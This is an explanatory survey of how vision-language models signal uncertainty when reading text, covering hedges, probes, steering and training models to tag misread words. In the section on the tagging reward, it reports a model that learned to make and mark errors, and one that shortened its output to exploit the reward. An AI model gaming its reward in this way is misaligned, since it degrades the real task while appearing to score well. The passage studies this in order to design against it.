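Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *VisionTrap*, did use images, but their task was not to read text. They asked unanswerable questions, such as what a mechanical horse in a picture consumes to keep running. In early trials, models often recognized in their reasoning that a question had no answer but still gave a confident one. The researchers therefore told the models to return a code if they thought the answer was uncertain, so the main results measure abstention and not hedging. (Hesitation inside a reasoning trace is a separate signal, and users may never see it.)

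### What readers infer from the wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how people respond to hedges. They told 25 people that an AI agent called Marvin would help them name little-known capital cities. Participants saw only the beginning of each reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose between relying on Marvin and looking up the answer later. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers, but relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the wording was confident or was a plain statement such as "The answer is...".

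People thus took statements without a hedge to be certain. Almost every line of a transcription is unhedged, so going by this result, readers would take the misread lines to be as certain as the correct ones.

The researchers then had new groups of 25 play 50 rounds each, with feedback after every choice. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking up the answer themselves. In one group, Marvin used confident wording only for correct answers and hedges only for wrong ones. At first, players relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, these shares were 99% and nearly 1%.

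In another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on such answers 73% of the time. These errors made players worse at using reliable wording later. Marvin's wording was fully reliable in the remaining 30 rounds, but players made the right choice in only 86% of them, compared with 97% over the whole game in the group where the wording was always reliable.

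This is encouraging for calibrated hedges, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Players learned immediately whether each answer was right, while someone who accepts a misread date may never find out. Marvin's hedges also separated right from wrong answers far more cleanly than real hedges do. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the 20% of participants who scored lowest.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used real models' answers, again to text-only questions. In its first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates had an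 AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities.

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions that spread the models' confidence over a wide range, and the models answered 50% to 63% of them correctly. People may overestimate less when a model is nearly always right, such as when it reads clean print.

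In a second experiment, 179 people read answers that varied in wording and length. They gave lower estimates of an answer's chance of being correct when the explanation began with "I am not sure". Longer explanations raised their estimates without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A VLM's long explanation of how it read a date could likewise increase users' trust, whether or not the reading was correct.

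Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only readers' estimates for answers where the two agreed. The remaining estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but these did not become more accurate. The hedges helped people recognize doubtful answers but not replace them with correct ones. A reader who recognizes doubt about a date on a receipt can at least look at it again.

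Hedges also work differently across languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and showed them the beginnings of answers in English and in their other language. They estimated how often a reader would rely on a strongly worded wrong answer by multiplying the rate at which participants relied on strong wording by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong.

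| Language | Reliance on strong wording | GPT-4o's error rate with strong wording | Estimated reliance on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its answers had weak wording. But people who read answers in both languages were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, which is consistent with hedges being common in ordinary Japanese speech. Translating a model's hedges word for word could therefore change how much readers trust the model.

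The last column of the table needs some care because it combines reliance rates from geography questions with error rates from exam questions. It also covers only strongly worded answers, which were a minority in Japanese, so it doesn't give a Japanese reader's overall risk.

### Readers who cannot check the image

A sighted person who doubts a reading can check it against the original text. Many blind people and people with low vision use AI tools to read text and describe images because they can't do this. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) studied how blind people verify and contest the errors of such tools. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on 3D modelling for blind and low-vision makers, summarizes earlier research which found that blind users develop various ways to verify AI output, but that errors remain hard to detect without sight. That research also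 found that some users think the tools are more authoritative than they are.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) describes some of these strategies. People learn which errors a tool tends to make and watch for them. When accuracy or security matters most, they often ask a sighted person, which can mean giving up some privacy if the text is a bank letter.

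Knowing a tool's typical errors helps users catch those that sound wrong, but a date with a misread digit can still be plausible, and a screen reader will read it out like any other date. *Beyond Being Accurate* notes that blind users cannot access visual explanations such as heat maps, and the same would apply to Kaltchenko's coloured maps of uncertain passages. A hedge in words is more accessible because a screen reader speaks it along with the text.

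The 2025 study of variations shows blind and low-vision users how descriptions from several AI sources differ, so that they will be appropriately sceptical. This approach would help with the receipt whose date readings split six to four. It wouldn't help with the other receipt if every source misread its date as "18 May", and the agreement might make the user more confident in the error. Asking someone who can see the receipt would resolve both cases.

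*Beyond Being Accurate* also reports that blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image by touch, in several layers of detail, than when they read an AI-generated caption. The finding is about pictures in general. Touch might reveal that a page's layout makes no sense, but it probably wouldn't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8.

### The cost of too much hedging

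An answer without a hedge can sound certain, but a model that adds "probably" to every field helps a reviewer no more than the flat confidence score in the invoice example.

*VisionTrap* reports an extreme case, involving abstention rather than hedges. The small VLM LLaVA called 96.7% of the unanswerable questions uncertain, the highest share of the four models tested. But it also called 97.2% of 1,000 ordinary, answerable questions about images uncertain, so users could not tell from its abstentions whether a question had an answer.

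Hedging individual words wastes readers' time if the model hedges too many of them. Suppose a model misreads three words in a 300-word letter. If it hedges 12 words, including those three, a reader can find every error by checking 12 words. If it hedges 150, the reader has to check half the letter to find the same three errors.

Zhou and colleagues also tested underconfidence. In one group, Marvin hedged five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right choice in only 66% of the rounds with misleading wording, because they looked up answers they could have accepted. In the later, reliable rounds, they reached 98%, compared with 86% for players who had seen confident errors. In this experiment at least, people recovered more easily from too much hedging than from too little.

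People who rate answers tend to give hedged ones lower ratings, and developers use such ratings to train models. Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings to score answers during training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident wording 0.82 and hedged wording −1.86. In the rating data, hedges were slightly more common in the answers people rejected (5.02%) than in those they preferred (4.47%). This may be one reason models of that period rarely hedged unless asked.

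The alternative to hedging is to withhold doubtful answers, but this also removes correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a 25% error rate and a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Invoice extraction on DocILE had a similar error rate and AUROC. Hedging would keep the correct answers available, but someone would still have to check many of them.

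Yona and colleagues accept that constant hedging annoys users and suggest hedging only the doubtful part of a response, such as one date. In a transcription, that would mean marking individual words, which a model may need special training to do. In field extraction, a hedge can break the software that receives the output, because a program that accepts only dates may fail on "probably 18 May". The doubt then has to go in a separate field, and the program's designer has to decide whether to show it to the user.

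## Error signals inside the model that its answer does not express

Token probabilities, stated confidence and hedges are all part of a model's output. Before it writes each token, a VLM also calculates many thousands of intermediate numbers, some of which differ between right and wrong readings. Anyone who can record these numbers can use them to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors. On questions about text in images, probes have done somewhat better than other signals when the new questions resembled the training questions. On unfamiliar data, repeated sampling often did better than probes.

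### Hidden states, attention and probes

A VLM's decoder is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token, including the visual tokens that represent the image. In the language models used by *Grounding Probes* (2026), each hidden state has between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers.

Each layer also has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that transcription depends on a small set of heads, which overlap with those that retrieve and copy text. The weights on the visual tokens therefore give some indication of which part of the image contributed to a digit.

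The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the hidden state h, converted to a probability:

p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Someone labels a set of outputs as right or wrong, and a program fits the weights w and the constant b to those labels. The VLM does not change. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the estimated chance of error rises as h moves along it.

This kind of probe is linear, so it finds only information that the hidden states encode linearly. A probe with several layers may predict errors better, but *Grounding Probes* warns that it can also compute the answer on its own, which makes its success weaker evidence about what the VLM represents.

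### Latent Representation Probing

The main test on reading comes from Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, who call their method Latent Representation Probing (LRP). Their motivating example is a speed limit of 50 mph misread as 60 mph. They used two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, and four benchmarks of questions about text:

- OCRBench v2 has 10,000 questions on text recognition, documents and related tasks.
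- SEED-Bench-2-Plus has about 2,300 questions on charts, maps and web pages.
- HierText consists of photographs and documents with annotated text, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,612 questions.
- EgoTextVQA has questions about text in first-person videos. The researchers used 4,848 of them, from outdoor driving.

The researchers trained the probes on 60% of each benchmark, chose settings on 20% and tested on the rest. For each answer, they averaged the hidden states or attention weights over all the answer's tokens. They tried three designs. The first combines the data from all layers and gives it to one probe. The second uses only attention to the visual tokens, averaged into one number per head and layer. The third trains a separate probe for each layer, keeps the five that did best on the 20% used to choose settings, and takes a majority vote.

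The main measure is abstention accuracy, the share of correct decisions, where answering is correct if the answer is right and abstaining is correct if it is wrong:

abstention accuracy = (right answers given + wrong answers withheld) / N

(The actual calculation also accounts for answers that earn partial credit.) The table shows Qwen's results on each benchmark and the averages for both models. Self-consistency here is the average character-level similarity between the answer and five sampled answers. The trained judge is a VLM fine-tuned to predict whether an answer is correct.

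| Signal | OCRBench v2 | SEED-Bench-2-Plus | HierText | EgoTextVQA | Qwen average | Gemma average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.665 | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.681 | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Stated confidence, 1 to 5 | 0.592 | 0.654 | 0.536 | 0.635 | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Self-consistency | 0.677 | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.644 | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Told to answer "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.418 | 0.529 | 0.427 | 0.336 | 0.427 | 0.504 |
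| Trained judge | 0.768 | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.634 | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Total attention to the image, no probe | 0.587 | 0.605 | 0.464 | 0.636 | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| Probe on attention to the image | 0.768 | 0.735 | 0.659 | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.737 (no video) |
| Probe on hidden states, layers joined | 0.781 | 0.735 | 0.678 | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.669 |
| Probes on hidden states, majority vote | 0.789 | 0.763 | 0.709 | 0.738 | 0.750 | 0.727 |

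The majority vote had the best average over the four benchmarks for both models. Its lead over the strongest competitor was 2.8 percentage points for Qwen (against the trained judge) and 1.3 points for Gemma (against self-consistency), so the 7.6% improvement in the paper's abstract gives too favourable an impression. HierText's test set has only about 320 questions, so differences of a few points there could be due to chance.

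The scores should be compared with the baseline of a system that abstains on everything, whose abstention accuracy would equal the model's error rate. For Qwen, that rate was about 0.56 on OCRBench v2 and 0.63 on the videos. The trained judge scored 0.634 on Qwen's video answers, about the same as the baseline, because it rejected practically all of them. The majority vote beat the baseline by 10 points on the videos and by 23 on OCRBench v2.

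On HierText, self-consistency scored higher than the probe for Gemma, 0.771 against 0.715, but the two methods apparently did not judge the same set of answers. The published scores imply that Gemma's error rate was 63% in the self-consistency test and 56% in the probe test. That difference in error rate is enough to explain why self-consistency scored higher.

Total attention to the image predicted errors poorly when used without a trained probe, although it comes from the same internal activity. This fits the evidence from Greek and Arabic editions that a model can misread a word while relying heavily on the image. The pattern of attention across heads and layers predicts errors better than the total amount, but a probe needs labeled answers to learn that pattern.

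In all these tests, models answer questions about text and get roughly 40% to 60% wrong. They may fail by finding the wrong sign or misunderstanding a chart. LRP has not been shown to solve the different problem of finding the few wrong characters in a transcript of a clean page.

### Why "I don't know" was so rare

Telling the models to answer "I don't know" when uncertain gave the worst average for Qwen and one of the worst for Gemma. The published scores imply that Qwen almost never abstained on any benchmark. Gemma abstained on about 6% of the OCRBench v2 questions, although it got about 60% wrong. When the models abstained, they were nearly always right to.

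Yao and colleagues conclude that small VLMs cannot reflect on their own answers. But probes found information about errors in the same two models, which suggests a narrower explanation, that this information does not lead the models to abstain. To abstain, a model has to make "I don't know" more probable than the first token of an answer, and the internal differences a probe detects do not necessarily have that effect.

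The instruction also left the model to decide what counts as uncertain. The researchers used labelled answers to choose thresholds for token probability, stated confidence and self-consistency, which gave those methods an advantage over the instruction.

### Why middle layers often worked best

On three of the four benchmarks, probe accuracy rose from the early to the middle layers and then fell towards the end. It peaked around layers 15 to 20 in Qwen and 20 to 30 in Gemma.

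Early layers probably come too soon to carry a signal of failed reading, because earlier research described in *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) places the processing of text in images in the middle-to-late layers. The last layers prepare the choice of the next token, so they may keep the chosen digit but lose signs that another digit was plausible. Yao and colleagues also cite evidence that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, changes the final layers most and harms calibration there. They did not compare their models before and after this training, so this explanation remains untested for reading.

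Other tasks show a similar but weaker pattern. In *CLOSE* (2026), a study of imaginary objects in descriptions of photographs, the signal was strongest 40% to 60% of the way through the network. Schwartz (2026) built a detector for several kinds of error in VLM output in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*. The detector scored 0.333 using the input to the first layer and 0.372 using the middle of the network, and it still scored 0.371 near the end.

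On OCRBench v2, the probes also stayed accurate in the late layers. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the training data. So the error signal may persist to the end of the network but be harder to detect there with few examples.

### Performance on unfamiliar data

A probe is useful only if it works on text that nobody has labelled. Yao and colleagues first tested probes trained on HierText on four altered versions of that dataset. They masked text with white boxes, added noise to the image, changed questions to refer to text that didn't exist, or put a phrase such as "I'm not sure" before the model's answer. Average abstention accuracy was 0.825, higher than on the original questions.

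This result is weaker than it looks, because if masking the text makes nearly every answer wrong, a probe that always outputs "abstain" will score well. The result for the added phrase is even harder to interpret. The phrase doesn't make an answer wrong, so a probe that responds to it may be detecting doubtful wording rather than errors.

Moving to a different benchmark was a harder test. The table gives average abstention accuracy on benchmarks the researchers did not use for training. For self-consistency, they used the first benchmark only to set the threshold.

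| Model | Benchmark used for training | Self-consistency | Trained judge | Attention probe | Hidden-state probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | OCRBench v2 | 0.631 | 0.639 | 0.646 | 0.668 |
| Qwen | SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.601 | 0.537 |
| Qwen | HierText | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.631 |
| Qwen | EgoTextVQA | 0.642 | 0.632 | 0.639 | 0.623 |
| Gemma | OCRBench v2 | 0.694 | 0.637 | 0.703 | 0.672 |
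| Gemma | SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 0.685 | 0.673 | 0.575 | 0.611 |
| Gemma | HierText | 0.685 | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.586 |
| Gemma | EgoTextVQA | 0.740 | 0.549 | not tested | 0.577 |

Self-consistency had the highest or joint-highest average in six of the eight rows. The hidden-state probes did best on familiar data, but their scores fell the most on unfamiliar data. Qwen's probes, trained on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, scored 0.501 on OCRBench v2, worse than abstaining on every question.

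Training the probes on OCRBench v2, the largest and most varied benchmark, narrowed their gap with self-consistency. For Qwen, both kinds of probe then did better than self-consistency. For Gemma, self-consistency scored 0.749 and the attention probe 0.703 on the same two image benchmarks. The attention probe's overall average is higher only because it leaves out the videos, where self-consistency was weakest. Probes are still more practical because they need only one reading of the image, while self-consistency needs several.

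A probe may fail on new data because it has learned features that accompany errors in one collection of documents. Suppose a VLM misreads 30% of the fields on faxed invoices and 2% of those on clean ones. With equal numbers of both, a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.76 by detecting only fax noise, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5 on a batch of faxes alone. The problem also occurs in field extraction, where Harikrishnan P M, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) found in *VERDICT* that the advantage of hidden states over token probabilities did not reliably carry over to new types of form.

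### Missing evidence in physics videos

An experiment outside text reading separates what a model encodes from what it expresses. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, made 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. One video in each pair shows enough to answer a question about the outcome. In the other, the evidence is insufficient, for instance because a wall hides a collision or the video stops too early. (Some pairs instead keep the video and make the question unanswerable.)

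They scored 16 VLMs with a measure that rewards correct answers and selective abstention:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention rate − false abstention rate)

A model scores 0 if it always abstains or never abstains. When given no instruction about abstaining, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292. It abstained on 49% of the unanswerable items, while one version of GPT-5 with high reasoning effort abstained on 10%.

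Telling models explicitly to answer "I don't know" when evidence was insufficient helped the larger ones greatly. A version of Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 30% to 86%. Qwen3-VL-8B rose only from 28% to 39%, and its false abstentions increased from 1.1% to 8.9%. This instruction almost always failed in the LRP tests, but that failure may therefore be typical of small models and not of VLMs in general.

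The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B to tell answerable from unanswerable items. They trained the probes on one type of item and tested them on another. AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, and the researchers also found a signal in similar tests on two other open-weight models. The probes remained about as accurate on items where the model had confidently answered without enough evidence. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best layer for each test.

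To find out whether the signal affects behaviour, they used steering, which changes a hidden state while the model generates its answer:

h′ = h + α · v

Here v is the direction from the average hidden state for answerable items to the average for unanswerable ones, and α sets the strength. The researchers calculated v from one type of item and applied it to another, in eight combinations. With the "I don't know" instruction, adding v raised Qwen's average abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54% or 60%, depending on the prompt used to calculate v. Subtracting v lowered average abstention on unanswerable items from 67% to 32% or 27%. Both changes make the answers worse, but they show that v can influence abstention.

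Without the instruction, adding v raised Qwen's abstention on answerable items only from 0% to 1%. Pramono and colleagues infer that the ordinary prompt keeps the internal signal from reaching the output. LLaVA-Video-7B did not show this effect, so this part of the finding doesn't apply to every model.

The probes in this experiment predict missing evidence, not error. A faded digit might produce a similar signal, but a clear digit that the model misreads might not, because the evidence is in the image.

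### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

The closest analysis of stated confidence uses text-only models. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state.

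Both worked, but they used almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between two directions a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the confidence direction and the accuracy probe's direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer. When Miao and Ungar compared groups of ten directions instead of single ones, the groups were about as far apart as random groups. Changing a hidden state along the confidence direction can therefore change the model's stated confidence while barely changing the accuracy probe's estimate.

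Stated confidence may still be useful even if the two directions are orthogonal, because hidden states may tend to move along both together, for example on easy questions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which also studied text-only models, found evidence of a practical difference. It removed what stated confidence and a probability-based signal had in common, then measured how well the remainder of each predicted correctness. The average AUROC was 0.47 for stated confidence and 0.69 for the probability-based signal.

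The prompt also affected how closely the two directions aligned. When Qwen2.5-7B only rated its confidence, the cosine between them, measured a second way, was up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the cosine fell to as low as −0.63, so the directions were partly opposed. Asking a VLM for a reading and a confidence score together might have the same drawback, but nobody has shown this.

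Miao and Ungar steered models to bring their stated confidence closer to their accuracy. For each question, the accuracy probe estimated the chance of a correct answer. A program then steered the model along the confidence direction by the amount that should make it state that estimate as its confidence. On mathematics problems, this reduced the expected calibration error of stated confidence from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

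The steered number mostly repeats the probe's estimate, so a developer with a good probe could display that estimate instead. The probe also predicts before the model answers, so it can identify a hard question but cannot check the answer.

### What "the model knows" means

A successful probe shows that a classifier trained on labelled examples can predict errors from the model's internal activity. Researchers often summarize such results by saying that a model knows when it is wrong, but they do not show that the model can report its doubt or look again, as a person could. The LRP probes had four layers, so they may have combined information in ways that the VLM never does.

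Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to measure how often a model has the visual information it needs but fails to use it. They asked two VLMs about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs and probed each model's internal representation of the image for the correct answer. They estimate that the information was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. They stress that probing supports this conclusion but does not prove it, because a probe may rely on misleading cues or miss information that is there. Allowing for such mistakes, they estimate that the shares are at least 77.5% and 61.0%.

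Increasing the model's attention to the relevant object corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the right answer and 12% of the others. The difference supports the researchers' account, although most errors remained even when the information seemed to be present.

A model may sometimes use an internal error signal. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) predicted whether a text-only model would change its answer when given another chance. Stated confidence, token probabilities and other measures gave an AUROC of 0.919, and adding a probe raised it to 0.958. The probe's direction was almost orthogonal to the direction for how reliably the model could answer the question, so the probe seems to reflect the particular answer and not just the question's difficulty.

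In other cases the model may contain no error signal. Yona and colleagues argue that hidden states often lack the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. They note that probes for true and false statements generalize poorly, and that models make some factual errors with high internal confidence. Their evidence concerns facts recalled from memory, but a VLM that represents a 3 as an 8 from the first layers onward would pose the same problem.

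### Models that users cannot inspect

Probes require hidden states or attention weights, which a developer can record from an open-weight model but not from a closed one such as GPT-6 or Gemini. A provider could run probes on its own models and return a score to customers, who otherwise have only the output and, in some cases, token probabilities.

Researchers can instead give the image and the closed model's answer to a second, open model and probe that one. Schwartz did this with a 4-billion-parameter VLM, which marked suspect passages in text written by an undisclosed VLM. Misread text was one of five categories. Combined with a much larger judge, the small model reached an average rank correlation of 0.487 with human annotations across four languages. Adding text from a traditional OCR engine to its input improved its score slightly.

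The second model's hidden states reflect how well the first model's answer fits the second model's own reading of the image, not how the first model reached that answer. If both models misread a digit in the same way, the probe may miss the error.

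## Training models to mark or refuse what they cannot read

A probe can detect signs of error inside a model, but it does not change the transcription. Some researchers therefore train VLMs to mark suspect words in the transcription or leave a gap. Most VLM training and testing discourages this because it scores a blank no higher than a wrong guess.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best guess at a faded digit has a 30% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a correct reading and nothing for a wrong or blank one, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and leaving a blank earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such grading is a main reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. They show that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Nine of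 the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

None of the ten tests transcription, but the usual measure of transcription, character error rate (CER), penalizes abstaining even more heavily. If the page has the name "Martin", leaving it out counts as six edits and writing "[illegible]" counts as ten, while writing the wrong name "Marlin" counts as only one.

Rewards used in training can have the same effect. *LightOnOCR* used automatic checks such as pass-or-fail tests on synthetic documents. If a test checks for a particular string, a gap fails just as a wrong word does. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) describes one reward for parsing documents faithfully, one for answering questions consistently and one that discourages overlong or repetitive output. As described, none of them gives credit for marking a doubtful word.

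Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and scoring it accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so guessing the faded digit has an expected score of −6 and a blank is much better. (At 75% the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.)

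Such a penalty would discourage only guesses to which the model assigns a low probability. With the invented odds used earlier, the model gives "them" a probability of about 95% where the page has "theme". At a threshold of 90%, writing "them" has an expected score of 0.5, so the model would gain nothing by abstaining.

### Marking doubtful words

*Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes uncertainty-aware OCR, in which the model may guess but is trained to put tags around the passages it is likely to have misread. The abstract outlines the method and gives the main result, an F1 score of 0.685 for the tags. The training details and other scores are less certain because they come from a second-hand summary by Paper Notes.

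The training starts with the model's own mistakes. An ordinary VLM transcribes damaged pages, and a program compares each transcription with the true text and puts tags around the errors. If the model left something out, the program tags the nearest word. The researchers fine-tune the model on 48,000 image-transcription pairs. Since this teaches the model to reproduce faulty text, they mix in clean pages with correct transcriptions.

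Fine-tuning teaches the model to use the tags, but it scores one token at a time, and whether a tag is in the right place depends on the whole transcription. The second stage is therefore reinforcement learning on 107,520 images, which scores whole transcriptions. The reward is

R = max{0, (1 − e) + λ · η · e · F}

Here e is the edit distance between the transcription and the true text, scaled between 0 and 1. F measures how well the tags match the errors, and λ is the weight on marking. The factor η is normally 1.

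F combines precision (P), the share of marked words that are wrong, with recall (r), the share of wrong words that are marked:

F = (1 + β²) · P · r / (β² · P + r)

With β = 1, this is the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. The researchers used β = 0.5 in the reward, which gives precision more weight and so discourages unnecessary marks.

### One marked line

Suppose a blurred receipt has the line "Paid Martin forty pounds for two carts of dry hay". The model's transcription, with braces for the tags, is:

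Paid {Marlin} four pounds for {ten carts} of dry bay

Four of the ten words are wrong: "Marlin", "four", "ten" and "bay". Two of the three words the model marked, "Marlin" and "ten", are errors. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.57. A reader who checks only the marked words will correct the name and the number of carts but not the sum of money.

With β = 0.5, F is 0.625. The table gives the reward for this line and some alternatives at three values of λ, with η = 1.

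| Transcription of the ten words | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right, none marked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four wrong, none marked | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four wrong, marked as above | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Four wrong, exactly those marked | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| All wrong, all marked | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

If the marking is perfect, F is 1 and the reward becomes 1 − (1 − λ)e. When λ is below 1, the reward falls as errors increase. When λ is 1, errors don't lower the reward as long as the model marks them. When λ is above 1, a transcription in which every word is wrong and marked gets the highest reward. The researchers set λ to 0.9. When they tried 1, the F1 of the tags rose to 0.811 but word accuracy fell from 0.839 to 0.767, because the model had learned to make errors and mark them.

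Keeping λ below 1 doesn't remove this incentive entirely. A page of 100 words with ten unmarked errors earns 0.90. If the model misreads ten more words and marks only those, the reward rises to 0.95. Marking the original ten instead would earn 0.99, so marking the real errors is still the better strategy, but a model that can't find them could gain by adding obvious ones. The trained model doesn't seem to have done this much, since its accuracy is almost the same as the untagged model's.

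The factor η closes another loophole, in which the model tags one word and skips the rest of the paragraph. Omitted text counts as marked if it lies next to a tagged passage, so the model could get credit for both. When the lengths of the transcription and the true text differ by more than a factor of about 1.3, η drops to 0.5 and halves the reward for marking. Without η, the model shortened its output, and F1 fell to 0.577.

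With reinforcement learning alone and no starting labels, the model hardly ever produced useful tags, and F1 was 0.009. The best combination used starting labels that marked individual characters and a reward that counted whole words. Starting labels that marked whole words, with a reward that counted characters, reached an F1 of 0.300, about the same as randomly placed starting tags with the same kind of reward (0.298).

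### Results on Blur-OCR

Guan and colleagues tested the method on Blur-OCR, a benchmark with 2,048 test images. They made it from Project Gutenberg books by lowering the resolution of page images and adding noise, blur, background textures and obstructions. The scores below are word-level.

| System | F1 of the marks | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
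| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, marks from token entropy | 0.410 | 0.840 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.491 | 0.826 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, trained to mark | 0.622 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained to mark | 0.638 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to mark | 0.685 | 0.839 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which are about equally accurate. Marking errors by the entropy of the model's token probabilities gave an F1 of 0.410, while the trained tags gave 0.685. Training therefore made errors easier to locate but left their number about the same.

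The three general VLMs did worse than a rule that marks every word. That rule has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate, so at Claude Opus 4's accuracy it would have an F1 of about 0.42. These VLMs date from 2024 and 2025 and had no training in this use of tags, whereas Guan and colleagues' models were trained on more than 100,000 pages with the same kinds of damage. The general VLMs' low scores are therefore weak evidence of what newer models could do after similar training.

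The best model's recall was 0.62, so it left nearly 40% of its errors unmarked. Together with the F1, this implies a precision of about 0.77. On a page of 300 words, the model would make about 48 errors. It would mark 39 words, 30 of them wrong, and leave 18 errors among the other 261. Coverage is therefore 87%, and selective risk falls from 16% to 7%. That is a large reduction for little checking, but a reader who took every unmarked word as correct would still accept about one wrong word in 14.

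Unlike numerical scores, tags also don't rank words by how likely they are to be wrong, so a reviewer with time to check more words can't tell which unmarked ones to check next. The balance between missed errors and false alarms depends on β, which the developer sets before training. Raising β to 1.2 to favour recall made precision collapse and reduced F1 to 0.558.

### Leaving out what is hidden

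*Seeing is Believing?*, a paper from ByteDance, sets a different target. Its benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test questions about damaged identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents. The researchers took some images from existing datasets and made 200 synthetic templates with fictional personal details. They then blurred or covered parts of the answers in the images.

The model should copy clear characters, copy and mark those that are partly hidden but still recognizable, and replace those that nobody could recognize with a space. In the paper's example, the word "Beautiful" has six clear letters, a partly covered "e", and a completely hidden "t" and "i".

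To check the labels on 100 of the questions, the researchers cut each damaged character out of the image and showed it to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each model judged whether the character was visible, and people settled the disagreements. The judges saw one character at a time, so they couldn't use the rest of the word to identify the character.

The training resembles Guan and colleagues' method. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on artificial word images, with reasoning traces written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

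R = c₁ · s(unclear) + c₂ · s(clear) + c₃ · s(final)

The constants are weights. Each s is a similarity between the model's output and the correct one, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. The three similarities cover the unclear characters, the clear characters and the final answer.

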